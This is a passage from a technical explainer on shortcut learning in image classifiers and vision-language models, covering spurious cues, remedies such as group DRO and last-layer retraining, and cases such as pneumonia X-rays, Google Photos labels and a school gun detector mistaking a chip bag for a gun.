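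This design has no pasted edges or masks, but does not hold the rest of the scene constant. The team also kept only photographs that at least two of four classifiers had misclassified. The scores can be used to compare classifiers, but not to estimate how often a feeder in an ordinary photograph causes a classifier to wrongly report a hummingbird.

*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* argues that biased training pictures are not a particularly common or serious problem, because otherwise people would have many real examples to cite instead of an old fiction. The 322 features weaken the claim that such biases are rare, but they do not show how much harm the biases do in practice.

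### Why a heat map can mislead

Heat maps, like LIME's highlighting, mark the parts of a picture that seem to have influenced the answer. They are quicker than making new test pictures, and one revealed Dietterich's bubbles. But the viewer still has to guess which feature of the marked area the network used. A bright area along a dog's back could mean that the network used the dog's outline, or the contrast between a sharp dog and a blurred lawn.

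Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested heat maps and two other kinds of explanation on networks whose faults they knew. They added a text tag, stripes or a blurred background to the training pictures of one class. They counted a network as faulty if adding the same cue to other pictures switched its answer to that class more than 85 per cent of the time, and as normal if this happened less than 10 per cent of the time.

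The heat maps could reveal a visible cue, such as the tag, when the person checking already suspected it and tested pictures that contained it. They were less effective at revealing background blur, the cue in Landecker's network. They also sometimes suggested that a network relied on a cue when it did not.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. None of the explanations helped people detect the fault if they had not been warned about a possible cue. Among those who had been warned, only one method showed evidence of working, and only for visible cues. That method measures how much a network depends on a concept the user names, such as stripes.

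These results are consistent with LIME's success in the husky experiment, because snow is easy to see and many of the students already suspected it. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the broader conclusion, arguing that some explanations may reveal unknown cues. Either way, a heat map is best used to suggest a cue, which the researcher can then test by adding, removing or swapping it.

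### When is it a mistake to use the background?

People use backgrounds too. A brown shape in a distant field is more likely to be a cow than a seal, and anyone looking at a blurred photograph would take the field into account. A classifier that ignored the field would make more mistakes on ordinary pictures. Xiao and colleagues accept this, but add that people can recognise the object in most ImageNet pictures without its background, so the networks they tested seem to depend on backgrounds more than people do.

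The objection is partly valid for Spawrious. Every training picture with snow showed a Labrador, so the data fully supported predicting "Labrador" from snow. But a person asked to name a breed would look at a dachshund's short legs and ignore the snow. The network's answer was wrong because the label refers to the dog, which was clearly visible.

Background should therefore affect the label most when the object is hard to see, and little when it is clear. Neuhaus and colleagues call a spurious feature harmful if it alone can produce the label when the object is absent, as with the empty feeders. That is a good minimum standard, but a spurious feature can also do harm by making the classifier miss an object that is present in an unusual place. Ordinary test scores may not reveal either problem.

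Whether a cue is legitimate also depends on how people use the classifier's answer. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* discusses a skin-cancer classifier that was reportedly more likely to call a growth malignant if the photograph included a ruler, because dermatologists tend to measure the growths that worry them. As long as they keep doing so, the ruler is informative and may improve accuracy. But if a dermatologist wants a second opinion on a growth she has measured, the classifier's answer would be based partly on her own suspicion.

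Biologists who use camera traps have a similar problem. If they want to know whether a species has moved into a new area, a classifier that relies on where each animal usually lives will tend to miss the animals they are looking for. A pedestrian classifier that relied on crosswalks could score well on average but fail to recognise people crossing elsewhere, whom drivers are less likely to expect.

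## Why does training produce shortcuts, and can they be removed?

Ordinary training lowers the average error over all the training pictures, and a classifier can lower that error by using a shortcut that works on most of them. Developers who know which cue a classifier relies on can remove most of that cue's effect, though this usually lowers average accuracy by a few points. When the cue is unknown, the methods available in 2026 work on some test collections and fail on others.

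### One explanation for many failures

Geirhos and colleagues sort decision rules into four levels, each contained in the one before it:

1. All possible rules, including useless ones. Answering "star" whenever a picture contains a white pixel fails even on the training pictures, because moons contain white pixels too.
2. Rules that fit the training pictures. Some of them only memorise those pictures and fail on new ones.
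3. Rules that also work on new pictures from the same source. Shortcuts belong here, such as telling stars from moons by their position.
4. Rules that keep working when the pictures change in ways that should not matter, such as the size of the shape. This is the intended solution.

The paper argues more broadly that many separate failures of neural networks are instances of one phenomenon. Its examples include a pneumonia classifier that recognised which hospital an X-ray came from, a language model that picked the right side of an argument by looking for the word "not", and an Amazon hiring tool that inferred gender from the names of women's colleges. Standard networks also label a cat "elephant" if its image is edited to have an elephant's skin texture. In each case the data contained an unintended feature that predicted the label, and training rewards the use of any feature that does.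 According to the paper, larger datasets rarely solve this because many of the links are real, such as the one between grazing cows and the grass they mostly stand on.

The shortcut explanation is convincing where researchers can name the cue and change it, as Xiao and colleagues did with backgrounds. It is weaker as a general diagnosis because people can apply it to almost any failure on unfamiliar pictures. For example, a detector that misses a pedestrian in fog may rely on the right features, which the fog has hidden.

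Geirhos and colleagues also borrow a rule from animal psychology, that researchers should not credit a network with a high-level ability if a shortcut would explain its results. Researchers once thought that rats were telling the walls of a maze apart by colour, when the rats were smelling the paint. People can also assume a shortcut without evidence, as commentators on the Uber crash did when they assumed that the classifier relied on crosswalks, although nobody had published a test of it.

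### Dogs on grass, cats indoors

Suppose a developer trains a classifier on 1,000 pictures of dogs, 95 per cent of them on grass, and 1,000 pictures of cats, 95 per cent of them indoors. The classifier has two features. One identifies the background and is always correct, while the other identifies whether the animal has the shape of a dog or a cat and is correct 90 per cent of the time. Assume the features are independent given the label, so the shape feature is no more likely to be wrong about a dog indoors than about a dog on grass.

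The best way to combine the two features is to add their log-odds. Grass is 19 times as common in the dog pictures as in the cat pictures, so it adds ln 19 = 2.94 to the score for "dog", and an indoor background subtracts 2.94. A dog shape is nine times as common among the dogs, so it adds ln 9 = 2.20, and a cat shape subtracts 2.20. The classifier outputs "dog" if the total is above zero.

A dog-shaped animal indoors scores about −0.75, which corresponds to a 32 per cent chance of being a dog. Counting the pictures gives the same answer. The shape feature has the value "dog" for 45 of the 50 dogs indoors and 95 of the 950 cats indoors. Since 45 of these 140 animals are dogs, "cat" is the better guess.

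Because 2.94 is larger than 2.20, the background decides every case.

| Group | Share of training pictures | Accuracy with both features | Accuracy after balancing the backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs on grass | 47.5% | 100% | 90% |
| Dogs indoors | 2.5% | 0% | 90% |
| Cats indoors | 47.5% | 100% | 90% |
| Cats on grass | 2.5% | 0% | 90% |
| All pictures, in these shares | 100% | 95% | 90% |

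The first rule does well on the training objective. The usual loss for a picture is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label. Averaged over all the pictures, the loss is 0.12 for the rule that combines both features and 0.33 for a rule that uses only shape. Training minimizes this average, but neither the average loss nor the 95 per cent score shows that the classifier gets every dog indoors wrong. Researchers therefore also report accuracy in the group where the classifier does worst (worst-group accuracy), which here is zero.

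If the developer collects new pictures in which half the dogs and half the cats are on grass, the background's weight falls to ln 1 = 0. The classifier then relies on shape and is right 90 per cent of the time in every group. Its accuracy on pictures like the original ones drops by five points. Overall accuracy improves only if fewer than 90 per cent of the pictures users submit follow the old pattern, though a user who cares about dogs indoors may want the change anyway. A better shape feature would help without that loss. At 96 per cent accuracy, its weight would be ln 24 = 3.18, and the classifier would follow the shape whenever the two features disagreed.

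In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) proves that a simple classifier trained on unlimited data of this kind learns exactly these log-odds weights. Alavi also trained a real network on small photographs of cats and dogs with four artificial cues: a corner patch, a colour tint, a border and a faint grating. Each cue matched the label 95 per cent of the time, while the animals alone allowed only about 73 per cent accuracy. The network scored 99.2 per cent on ordinary test pictures and 0 per cent in its worst group.

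### Why training learns the easy feature

The shape feature in the example was ready-made, but a real network has to learn its features during training. It tends to learn the simple ones first and rely on them, which researchers call simplicity bias.

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, tested this bias with pictures made of two halves. The top half was a handwritten 0 or 1, and the bottom half was a photograph of a car or a truck. Zeros always came with cars and ones with trucks, so either half was enough to determine the label. Four widely used networks scored 100 per cent. Shuffling the vehicles among the test pictures had no effect on their answers, while shuffling the digits reduced their accuracy to chance. Yet a network trained on the vehicles alone reached 95.4 per cent, so the vehicles were not too hard to learn.

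In another experiment, with artificial numerical data, the researchers made the simple feature less reliable than the complex ones. A single threshold on the simple feature gave the right label 95 per cent of the time. The complex features always gave the right label, but the two labels alternated along them in seven bands. Small networks relied only on the simple feature and made errors on about 5 per cent of new data. When the researchers removed that feature, the same networks learned the complex ones and made no errors. The classifier in the dog-and-cat example used the more reliable feature, but these networks used a less reliable one because it was easier to fit.

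Training produces shortcuts partly because of how it adjusts a network. With the usual loss, each picture corrects the network in proportion to the probability it still gives to the wrong label. With two labels, that probability starts at about 50 per cent. Once the network has learned that grass means "dog" 95 per cent of the time, a dog on grass produces a correction only a tenth as strong, which does little to improve the shape feature. Dogs indoors still produce strong corrections, but a large network can memorise a few exceptions instead of learning shape. The networks trained by Shah and colleagues probably memorised exceptions, because they fitted at least 98 per cent of their training data but got only about 95 per cent of new data right.

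Most of this evidence comes from artificial or partly artificial pictures. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) explain that researchers build datasets with obvious features because "feature" has no general definition. They give a rigorous definition and proof, but only for networks much smaller than those in use.

### Training for the worst group

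Many remedies start by dividing the training pictures into groups. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, define a group as a combination of a label and a spurious feature, which gives the four groups in the table above. Let L₁ to L₄ be the average loss in each group, p₁ to p₄ the groups' shares of the training pictures, and θ the network's internal numbers. Standard training looks for the θ that minimises

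p₁L₁(θ) + p₂L₂(θ) + p₃L₃(θ) + p₄L₄(θ)

Dogs indoors have a share of 2.5 per cent, so their loss barely affects the total. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) drops the shares and minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

max { L₁(θ), L₂(θ), L₃(θ), L₄(θ) }

In the example, the background rule has a loss of 1.54 on dogs indoors, while the shape-only rule has a loss of 0.33 in every group. Group DRO therefore selects the shape-only rule. In practice, the algorithm keeps a weight for each group, raises the weights of groups with high losses, and updates the network to reduce the weighted loss.

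Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, tested group DRO on Waterbirds, a dataset they made by pasting cut-out birds onto photographs of water or land. Only 56 of its 4,795 training pictures show waterbirds on land. A large network can memorise all 4,795, which brings the loss close to zero in every group and leaves group DRO almost nothing to correct. A second task, recognising blond hair in the CelebA celebrity photographs, included few blond men. On that task, group DRO without further measures had the same worst-group accuracy as standard training, 41.1 per cent.

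The method worked once the researchers kept the networks from memorising, by penalising large internal numbers or stopping training early. With all settings tuned, worst-group accuracy rose from 63.7 to 91.4 per cent on Waterbirds and from 47.8 to 88.9 per cent on CelebA. Average accuracy fell from 97.0 to 93.5 per cent on Waterbirds and from 94.9 to 92.9 per cent on CelebA, a smaller loss than in the dog-and-cat example. With standard training instead of the new objective, the penalty cut worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to 21.3 per cent, because a network that cannot memorise the exceptions gets most of them wrong.

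Simply balancing the groups during training achieves much of the gain. When Sagawa and colleagues kept the ordinary loss but showed the network pictures from each group equally often, it scored 88.0 per cent in the worst group on Waterbirds and 83.3 per cent on CelebA. However, balancing slightly lowered performance on a language task, while group DRO raised it by 11 points.

### Retraining only the last layer

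A network that relies on the background may still have learned to recognise the animal. For *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022), Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson trained a standard network on their own version of Waterbirds. It scored 73.8 per cent in the worst group. When they replaced the backgrounds in the test pictures with plain grey, the same network scored 93.7 per cent, close to the 95.5 per cent of a network trained only on birds against grey.

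The last layer of an image classifier computes a weighted sum of features. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore refitted only that layer, using a small set of pictures with equal numbers from each group. This takes much less computation than training a whole network, and in Alavi's comparison of methods it raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 74.1 to 92.2 per cent.

Kirichenko and colleagues also repeated Shah and colleagues' experiment with a digit above a photograph. When the digit matched the label every time, the networks again relied on it alone. When it matched 99 or 95 per cent of the time, the networks also learned the photograph well enough for a refitted last layer to use it. Most real datasets contain some exceptions, so extreme simplicity bias may be less common in practice than the original experiment suggests.

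The Waterbirds networks probably already had useful features for birds, because Kirichenko and colleagues started with networks trained on ImageNet. Alavi's results support this. In a pretrained network, refitting the last layer on bird photographs with altered cues gave 95.7 per cent accuracy in the worst group, close to the 98.2 per cent from retraining everything. In Alavi's cat-and-dog network, which was trained from scratch, the same procedure reached only 19.0 per cent, against 71.3 per cent for full retraining, because the network had never learned a good animal feature for the last layer to use.

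### Changing the pictures

Developers can also edit the training pictures so that the cue stops predicting the label, for example by showing every bird on both land and water. When Alavi made exact background swaps in the Waterbirds dataset, accuracy on the worst-performing group reached 94.0 per cent, higher than with group DRO or last-layer retraining in the same comparison.

Waterbirds is an unusually easy case because its pictures are cut-outs placed on separate backgrounds. In an ordinary photograph, software has to find the animal and repaint everything else. With edits from an AI image editor, the score on Waterbirds was 80.0 per cent. On the three collections where Alavi could verify the edits, only 14 to 43 per cent of those that passed an automatic check had changed the type of background.

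An edit that changes the animal but keeps the old label does more damage. Alavi deliberately added such errors to a set of bird photographs with two cues, a background and a watermark, while correcting only for the background. When 5 per cent of the edits had this error, accuracy on the worst-performing group fell from 93.4 to 63.4 per cent. Anyone who generates training pictures automatically therefore needs people to check a sample of them.

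### When fixing one shortcut strengthens another

Photographs usually contain more than one misleading cue. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) introduced UrbanCars, a dataset in which the task is to tell city cars, such as hatchbacks, from country vehicles, such as trucks. Each picture has an urban or rural background and a second object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. In the training pictures, the background and the object each match the vehicle 95 per cent of the time. A network with standard training scored 97.6 per cent on similar pictures. Its accuracy fell by 15 percentage points when the background did not match the vehicle, by 11 when the object did not, and by 69 when neither did.

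The researchers then applied group DRO with group labels for the background only. The loss of accuracy from an unusual background shrank from 14.6 to 4.2 points, but the loss from an unusual object grew from 11.3 to 26.9 points. With labels for the object only, the loss from an unusual background doubled. The researchers named this effect after Whac-A-Mole, the arcade game in which hitting one mole makes another pop up. When group DRO had labels for both cues, it reduced both losses.

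Removing one shortcut may make the network rely more on the cue that remains, but Alavi's analysis contains a simpler mechanism, in which the removed shortcut had been offsetting part of the other's effect. To extend the dog-and-cat example, suppose that 80 per cent of the dogs wear a collar and 80 per cent of the cats do not. A collar then adds ln 4 = 1.39 to the score for "dog". A dog-shaped animal indoors with a collar scores 2.20 + 1.39 − 2.94 = 0.65, and the classifier correctly answers "dog". If the developer removes the influence of collars, the score falls to about −0.75 and the answer becomes "cat", even though the background's weight has not changed.

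Dogs indoors without a collar are the worst group in this version of the example. Their score rises from about −2.1 to −0.75, which is closer to a correct answer. Alavi proves that removing one shortcut never lowers worst-group accuracy in this simplified model, although it can harm other groups. The UrbanCars results fit this pattern. With background labels only, the loss of accuracy on pictures where both cues were unusual shrank from 68.5 to 56.5 points. In Alavi's bird photographs, correcting for the background raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5 to 93.4 per cent, but lowered accuracy from 97.3 to 93.5 per cent on pictures where only the watermark was misleading. A developer who fixes one shortcut should check every group before and after, because the classifier may get worse for some users even when the worst case improves.

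### When nobody knows the shortcut

Group DRO needs a group label for every training picture, and last-layer retraining needs them for a smaller set. To create these labels, someone must first suspect that the model relies on the background, then record the background of each picture. *ShortcutProbe* (2025) points out that this often takes expert knowledge and a lot of work. Many methods that train without group labels still use them to choose their settings.

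Pictures and class labels alone are not enough to identify the shortcut. The 2,000 dog and cat pictures would look the same if the two labels were meant to record outdoor and indoor pets. The background would then be the right feature, and the animal's shape would be the shortcut. A method that works without group labels has to make an assumption, often that a network learns the shortcut first.

That assumption fails when there are several shortcuts. After one pass through the UrbanCars training data, Li and colleagues' network gave answers that matched the background 83 per cent of the time and the object 61 per cent. After two passes, both figures were about 71 per cent. Just Train Twice, a method that treats a network's early mistakes as the neglected group, reduced reliance on the background but increased reliance on the object when the first network stopped after one pass. When the first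 network stopped after two passes, the method had the opposite effect.

Alavi's comparison from November 2026 tests several methods under the same conditions, so some scores are lower than the methods' inventors reported. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent. The two Spawrious columns show results on the dog-breed tests by Lynch and colleagues. The first test has one misleading setting for each breed, and the second has pairs of breeds that swap settings.

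| Method | Group labels? | Waterbirds | UrbanCars | CelebA | Spawrious, single | Spawrious, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | No | 74.1 | 20.0 | 44.8 | 55.1 | 34.1 |
| Group DRO | Yes | 86.3 | 80.5 | 87.6 | 80.1 | 40.2 |
| Last-layer retraining | Yes | 92.2 | 86.9 | 89.9 | 71.9 | 44.1 |
| ShortcutProbe | No | 85.6 | 88.5 | 82.4 | 55.1 | 32.7 |
| Alavi's method with AI-made edits | No | 80.0 | 72.0 | 42.8 | 73.2 | 46.5 |

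*ShortcutProbe* introduces a method that searches a trained network's internal features for likely shortcuts and corrects for them. The method recovered most of the lost accuracy on three collections, including CelebA, but none on Spawrious. Alavi's own method helped on Spawrious and failed on CelebA. A developer who did not know which shortcut a network had learned could not have known in advance which method to choose.

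Alavi's method first compares the pictures a network gets wrong with those it classifies most confidently. A language model uses the differences to guess which cues the network relies on, such as a forest background. An image editor then adds or removes each suspected cue, and the method keeps a guess only if the edit changes the network's scores more than an irrelevant edit of the same kind does. Finally, the method retrains the network on edited pictures.

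The guesses were better than the edits, and included the known shortcuts on Waterbirds, UrbanCars, CelebA and the first Spawrious test. When Alavi supplied exact editing tools for Waterbirds and UrbanCars, worst-group accuracy rose to about 94 per cent on both. This was a favourable test, because the short list of tools contained the right one. On CelebA, where the misleading cue is gender, an automatic check rejected the direct gender edit in one run, and two other runs yielded no usable edit.

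Even a few group labels can help a lot. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) describes a method that needs group labels only for validation pictures, which developers set aside for choosing settings. The method matched or beat several others that had group labels for every training picture. In results collected in *SAGE* (2026), DISC, which uses no group labels, reached 88.7 per cent accuracy in the worst group on Waterbirds, compared with 92.9 per cent for last-layer retraining.

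These comparisons probably overstate how well the methods work, because researchers have studied Waterbirds and CelebA for years and know what the shortcuts are. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations*, Delzer and Bender (2026) tested harder conditions, with few pictures, a very strong spurious correlation, and almost no exceptions to it in the validation set. Developers could hardly tell which settings worked, and software for finding the groups automatically performed poorly. Methods that use explanations of the network's decisions generally outperformed group DRO and last-layer retraining.

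The most consistent method in that study makes the smallest realistic edit that changes the network's answer, then asks a teacher whether the object itself has changed. If only the background has changed, the edited picture goes back into the training set with its original label. Bender helped develop this method, so an independent replication would be valuable. The method also needs a teacher who knows the right answer, but knowing the answer is usually much easier than identifying the shortcut in advance, since anyone can recognize a dog on a carpet.

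Averaging the answers of several networks requires no labels or edits. In a bachelor's thesis, *When Do Deep Ensembles Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Hidayat (2026) placed handwritten digits on photographs, gave each digit its own set of backgrounds, and then swapped the backgrounds between digits for the test. With eight backgrounds per digit, averaging eight networks raised accuracy from 71.3 to 88.4 per cent. With four backgrounds per digit, the shortcut was easier to learn, all the networks tended to learn it, and accuracy rose only from 37.5 to 42.1 per cent.

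Geirhos and colleagues accept that removing every shortcut may be impossible. A more modest aim is to find the groups of pictures on which a classifier fails and let people work out what the pictures in each group have in common. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) automates the search by sorting pictures into groups and ranking the groups by risk. In all five collections tested, the highest-ranked groups contained more errors than usual. But the search works only if the collection includes pictures the classifier gets wrong. If a developer has no pictures of dogs indoors, no method can use that collection to find out whether the dog-and-cat classifier fails on them.

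## Do shortcuts appear in products and in current models?

Researchers deliberately built shortcuts into the Waterbirds and UrbanCars datasets. Networks trained on chest X-rays collected by hospitals also learned to use misleading cues, though no one had planted them, and tests at hospitals not represented in the training data exposed the problem. Consumer products are harder to judge because companies rarely publish the image behind an error, let alone a test that changes one feature of it.

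### Recognising the hospital instead of the pneumonia

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) describes the pneumonia network that learned to recognise hospitals. The study used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and a network of hospitals in Indiana.

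About 34 per cent of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed signs of pneumonia, against roughly 1 per cent at the other two hospitals, so knowing the hospital helped greatly in predicting the diagnosis. The researchers scored classifiers as in the hummingbird test, where guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Ranking all the Mount Sinai X-rays above the NIH ones, without looking at any lungs, would score 0.861. Networks could easily do this, since they identified the hospital correctly for more than 99.9 per cent of the X-rays.

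A pneumonia network trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on new X-rays from those hospitals and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. Different patients or machines could explain the drop, so the researchers built training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each hospital. When the two rates were equal, the network did about as well in Indiana as at the two training hospitals. When one hospital had ten times the rate of the other, the score at the training hospitals rose, but the gain did not carry over to Indiana. This is strong evidence of a shortcut, because only the link between hospital and disease had changed.

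### COVID-19 X-rays

In 2020 many groups trained networks to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays, often taking the positive X-rays from one source and the negative ones from another. A network could then succeed by recognising the source. The networks in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* did very well on held-out X-rays from their own collection but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals. Heat maps highlighted, among other things, the letters that mark the left or right side of an X-ray. The researchers expected a second collection, drawn from a single region, to contain fewer such cues, but networks trained on it failed on outside X-rays in the same way.

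*Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues, 2021) describes another cue, lung size, which indicated the diagnosis because some collections took their ordinary pneumonia cases from children and their COVID-19 cases from adults. The researchers removed many such cues by working with nearly raw images. Their networks still scored a perfect 1.00 on sources used in training and, in the worst case, 0.38 on a new one. A score below 0.5 means that the network ranked patients in the wrong order more often than not.

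The main evidence for a shortcut in these two studies is the drop in performance. This is weaker than the evidence Zech and colleagues had, because a network can also do badly at a new hospital if patients there are at a different stage of the disease or the images are worse.

A more direct approach is to look for the cue in the collection itself. In 2023, *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* used "detectives", networks each trained to respond to a single image property, such as sharpness or contrast. If a detective can separate the COVID-19 patients from the others, the collection contains a shortcut. The detectives could do this in COVIDx, an open collection that computer scientists assembled, but not in three collections that medical professionals curated. This is a good reason to involve radiologists early, although the three collections may contain cues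 that no detective was trained to detect.

These studies all tested research models, not products that a regulator had cleared or a hospital had bought, so they do not show how common shortcuts are in clinical use. Many of the faulty models probably never reached a patient. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* cites a review from a year into the pandemic that found a lack of clinically viable models, and names shortcut learning as one major reason. A high score on a company's own test would not rule out a shortcut, since the pneumonia network also scored best where its shortcut worked. A hospital can run a more useful test on its own past X-rays, provided the company did not train the product on them.

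### The label that Google Photos lost

A couple of months after Google released its Photos app in May 2015, Jacky Alciné, a Black software developer, found that the app had labelled photographs of him and a friend "gorillas". Google apologised, and an executive said the company would stop applying the label and work on longer-term fixes, including better recognition of dark-skinned faces, according to PetaPixel's *Google’s Photos App is Still Unable to Find Gorillas* (2023).

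PetaPixel also reports Google's explanation that the training data included too few photographs of Black people. That is believable, but a shortage of examples could have caused the error with or without a shortcut. The network may have relied on the darkness of a face, which would be a shortcut, or it may have learned the features of dark-skinned faces so poorly that its answers for them were generally unreliable. Changing only the lighting or skin tone in the photographs could have separated these explanations. Google published no such test, and a shortcut remains plausible but unproven.

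Blocking a label changes the app's output but not the network. Google later told Wired, whose article the AI Incident Database reproduces, that it had removed "gorilla" from searches and image tags after the incident and also blocked "chimp", "chimpanzee" and "monkey". Eight years after the error, The New York Times' *Google’s Photo App Still Can’t Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple’s* (2023) reported that the block was effectively still in place and that Apple's app couldn't find gorillas either.

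The block is crude but understandable, because repeating the insult even once would harm Google far more than failing to find somebody's zoo pictures. However, outsiders can no longer check whether a newer network would still make the error.

### The linesman's head

In October 2020, an unmanned Pixellot camera filmed Inverness Caledonian Thistle's 1–1 draw with Ayr United for a pay-per-view stream. Its software was meant to follow the light-coloured ball, but it sometimes followed the sunlit bald head of a linesman, John McCrossan, according to the Inverness Courier's *Inverness Caley Thistle fans puzzled after unmanned camera followed linesman's head*. Viewers missed some of the action. STV News' *Camera confuses linesman’s bald head for ball during match* reports that the camera made this mistake "intermittently".

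A sunlit bald head and a pale football are both bright and round. A detector that relied on those two properties would work until another bright, round object came into view, which fits the definition of a shortcut. Pixellot, however, said only that it knew of the problem and was working on it. The tracking software may also have contributed. If players briefly hid the ball, the software might have started following the most ball-like object nearby, and a linesman is rarely far from play. The shortcut is again plausible and untested, though putting a cap on the linesman would have been a simple test.

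### The crisp packet in Baltimore County

On 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was with friends outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, after football practice when he finished a bag of Doritos and put the empty bag in his pocket. Minutes later, police officers pointed guns at him, ordered him to the ground and handcuffed him, he told The Baltimore Banner, but they found only the bag.

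Omnilert, a system that searches footage from the school district's cameras for firearms, mistook a Kenwood student's bag of chips for a gun. Trained safety staff review each alert and either cancel it or pass it to the police, according to East County Times' *BCPS Omnilert Mistakens Kenwood Student's Bag of Chips for Gun*. They cancelled this one. The only minute-by-minute timeline comes from Particle News, a news summary site that cites district records. It puts the alert at 7:04 p.m. and the cancellation no later than 7:06. The school's principal reported the alert at 7:17, and police arrived at about 7:23. She had not realised that staff had cancelled the alert, ABC 17 News reported, and she told the school's resource officer, who called the local police.

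The human reviewers caught the software's mistake within about two minutes. Allen was handcuffed because the principal acted on an alert that was no longer valid.

An Omnilert spokesman blamed the software's error on unusual lighting, the colours on the bag and the way Allen was holding it, according to Campus Safety's *Bag of Chips Mistaken for Gun by Maryland High School*. Bad lighting can hide an object's shape from any detector. The grip is more suggestive of a shortcut, because if the people in the training pictures who held something that way were mostly holding guns, the network could have learned the hand's position instead of the weapon. This is a guess, since the company declined to release the image and nobody has published a test with the same bag in other hands or better light. The case for a shortcut is weaker here than for the other two product errors.

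Government Technology reported that the district and Omnilert both said the system had worked as designed, and that the superintendent, Myriam Rogers, defended its use. The claim has some basis, because a gun detector backed by a human reviewer is expected to produce some false alarms. The district has more than 7,000 cameras, so one false alert per camera per year would give staff about 19 a day to review. Guns at schools are rare enough that nearly all alerts could be false even with a good detector, so what happens after staff cancel an alert matters a great deal. The district and the company have not published how many alerts staff cancel.

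Julian Jones, a county councilman and former fire chief, asked for a review of the procedures, and school officials agreed that staff needed retraining, according to The Baltimore Banner.

### Three-legged birds and four-striped logos

A vision-language model, the kind used in chatbots that can discuss an uploaded photograph, takes images and text as input and answers in text. It is trained on an enormous amount of writing as well as on pictures, so it is strongly biased toward answering that a chicken has two legs before it processes any particular photograph. This creates another possible shortcut, because the model can give the correct number without using the legs visible in the image.

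In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) tested five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, for shortcuts using 1,392 images. Many showed a familiar thing with one detail changed, such as a bird with three legs, a dog with five, an Adidas logo with four stripes, or a flag with a star missing. The questions were neutral, such as "How many legs does this animal have?" The models answered every question correctly on a small set of unaltered pictures, but their accuracy averaged 17 per cent on the altered ones and 1 per cent on birds with an extra leg.

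About 76 per cent of all answers were the wrong ones that the researchers had predicted from common knowledge, such as "two" for the number of legs on a three-legged bird. Models that were merely bad at counting would have spread their errors more widely. Adding the subject's name to the picture, such as "Adidas", lowered accuracy by another two to six points.

Newer models do much better on this test. The table starts with the best of the five models from 2025. The August 2026 score comes from *SABRE* (2026). The October score comes from AnotherWrapper (2026), a third-party leaderboard, and the November scores come from *BaseRSI* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026).

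| Model | Published | Correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | May 2025 | 20.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | August 2026 | 60.3 |
| Seed 2.1 Pro | October 2026 | 83.6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | November 2026 | 50.8 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | November 2026 | 62.8 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | November 2026 | 74.7 |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because Zhang and colleagues used only 128 of the questions and the leaderboard collects scores that others have published. GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 are also not their companies' strongest models. But these differences are far too small to explain a rise from 20 per cent to between 51 and 84 per cent in a year and a half.

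It is less clear how far the improvement extends beyond this test, because the test has been public since May 2025 and developers may have trained on similar pictures. *SABRE* introduces 600 new, automatically generated images that also contradict what one would expect to see, and Gemini 3.5 Flash got 22 per cent of them right. The model scored between 70 and 90 per cent on four older tests of the same general kind. The new images were designed to find the blind spots of current models, so the low score is weak evidence about everyday use, but it shows that the weakness still exists.

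### Can the models count the legs?

A model that says a three-legged peacock has two legs may be unable to count the legs, or it may be able to count them but still give the usual answer. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, tried to distinguish these explanations by putting worked examples in the prompt, such as a picture of a five-legged dog with the answer "5". These examples don't change the model's weights, so any improvement has to come from abilities the model already has.

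With 16 examples, the largest model in the study, Qwen3-VL 235B, improved by 27 percentage points on pictures that contradicted expectation but only 3 points on ordinary pictures. This gap suggests that the examples did not mainly teach the answer format, which should have helped about equally on both groups. Models from five families, each with roughly 30 billion parameters, gained between 10 and 30 points on the two groups combined. The smallest models benefited less, and worked examples could not make up for weak visual skills.

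The experiment supports the view that expectation often overrides what the model can extract from the image. However, half of the examples showed something odd where possible, so they also taught the model that odd animals were common in this test. Giving less weight to an expectation reduces accuracy when the expectation is right, as in the earlier dog-and-cat calculation. The 235B model's accuracy at counting legs on ordinary animals fell by 6 points, so the change would do more harm than good for someone whose photographs contain only ordinary peacocks.

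Zhang and colleagues got a similar improvement by having Qwen3.8-27B study its own failures and propose remedies. They wrote two of these remedies, a finer view of the image and a counting procedure, into the model's internal numbers, which raised its score on the altered pictures from 74.7 to 91.1 per cent. The finer view alone raised it only to 78.4 per cent, so most of the gain depended on making the model count step by step. However, the model had practised on other questions from the same test, and its average gain on five tests it had not practised on was about 6 points.

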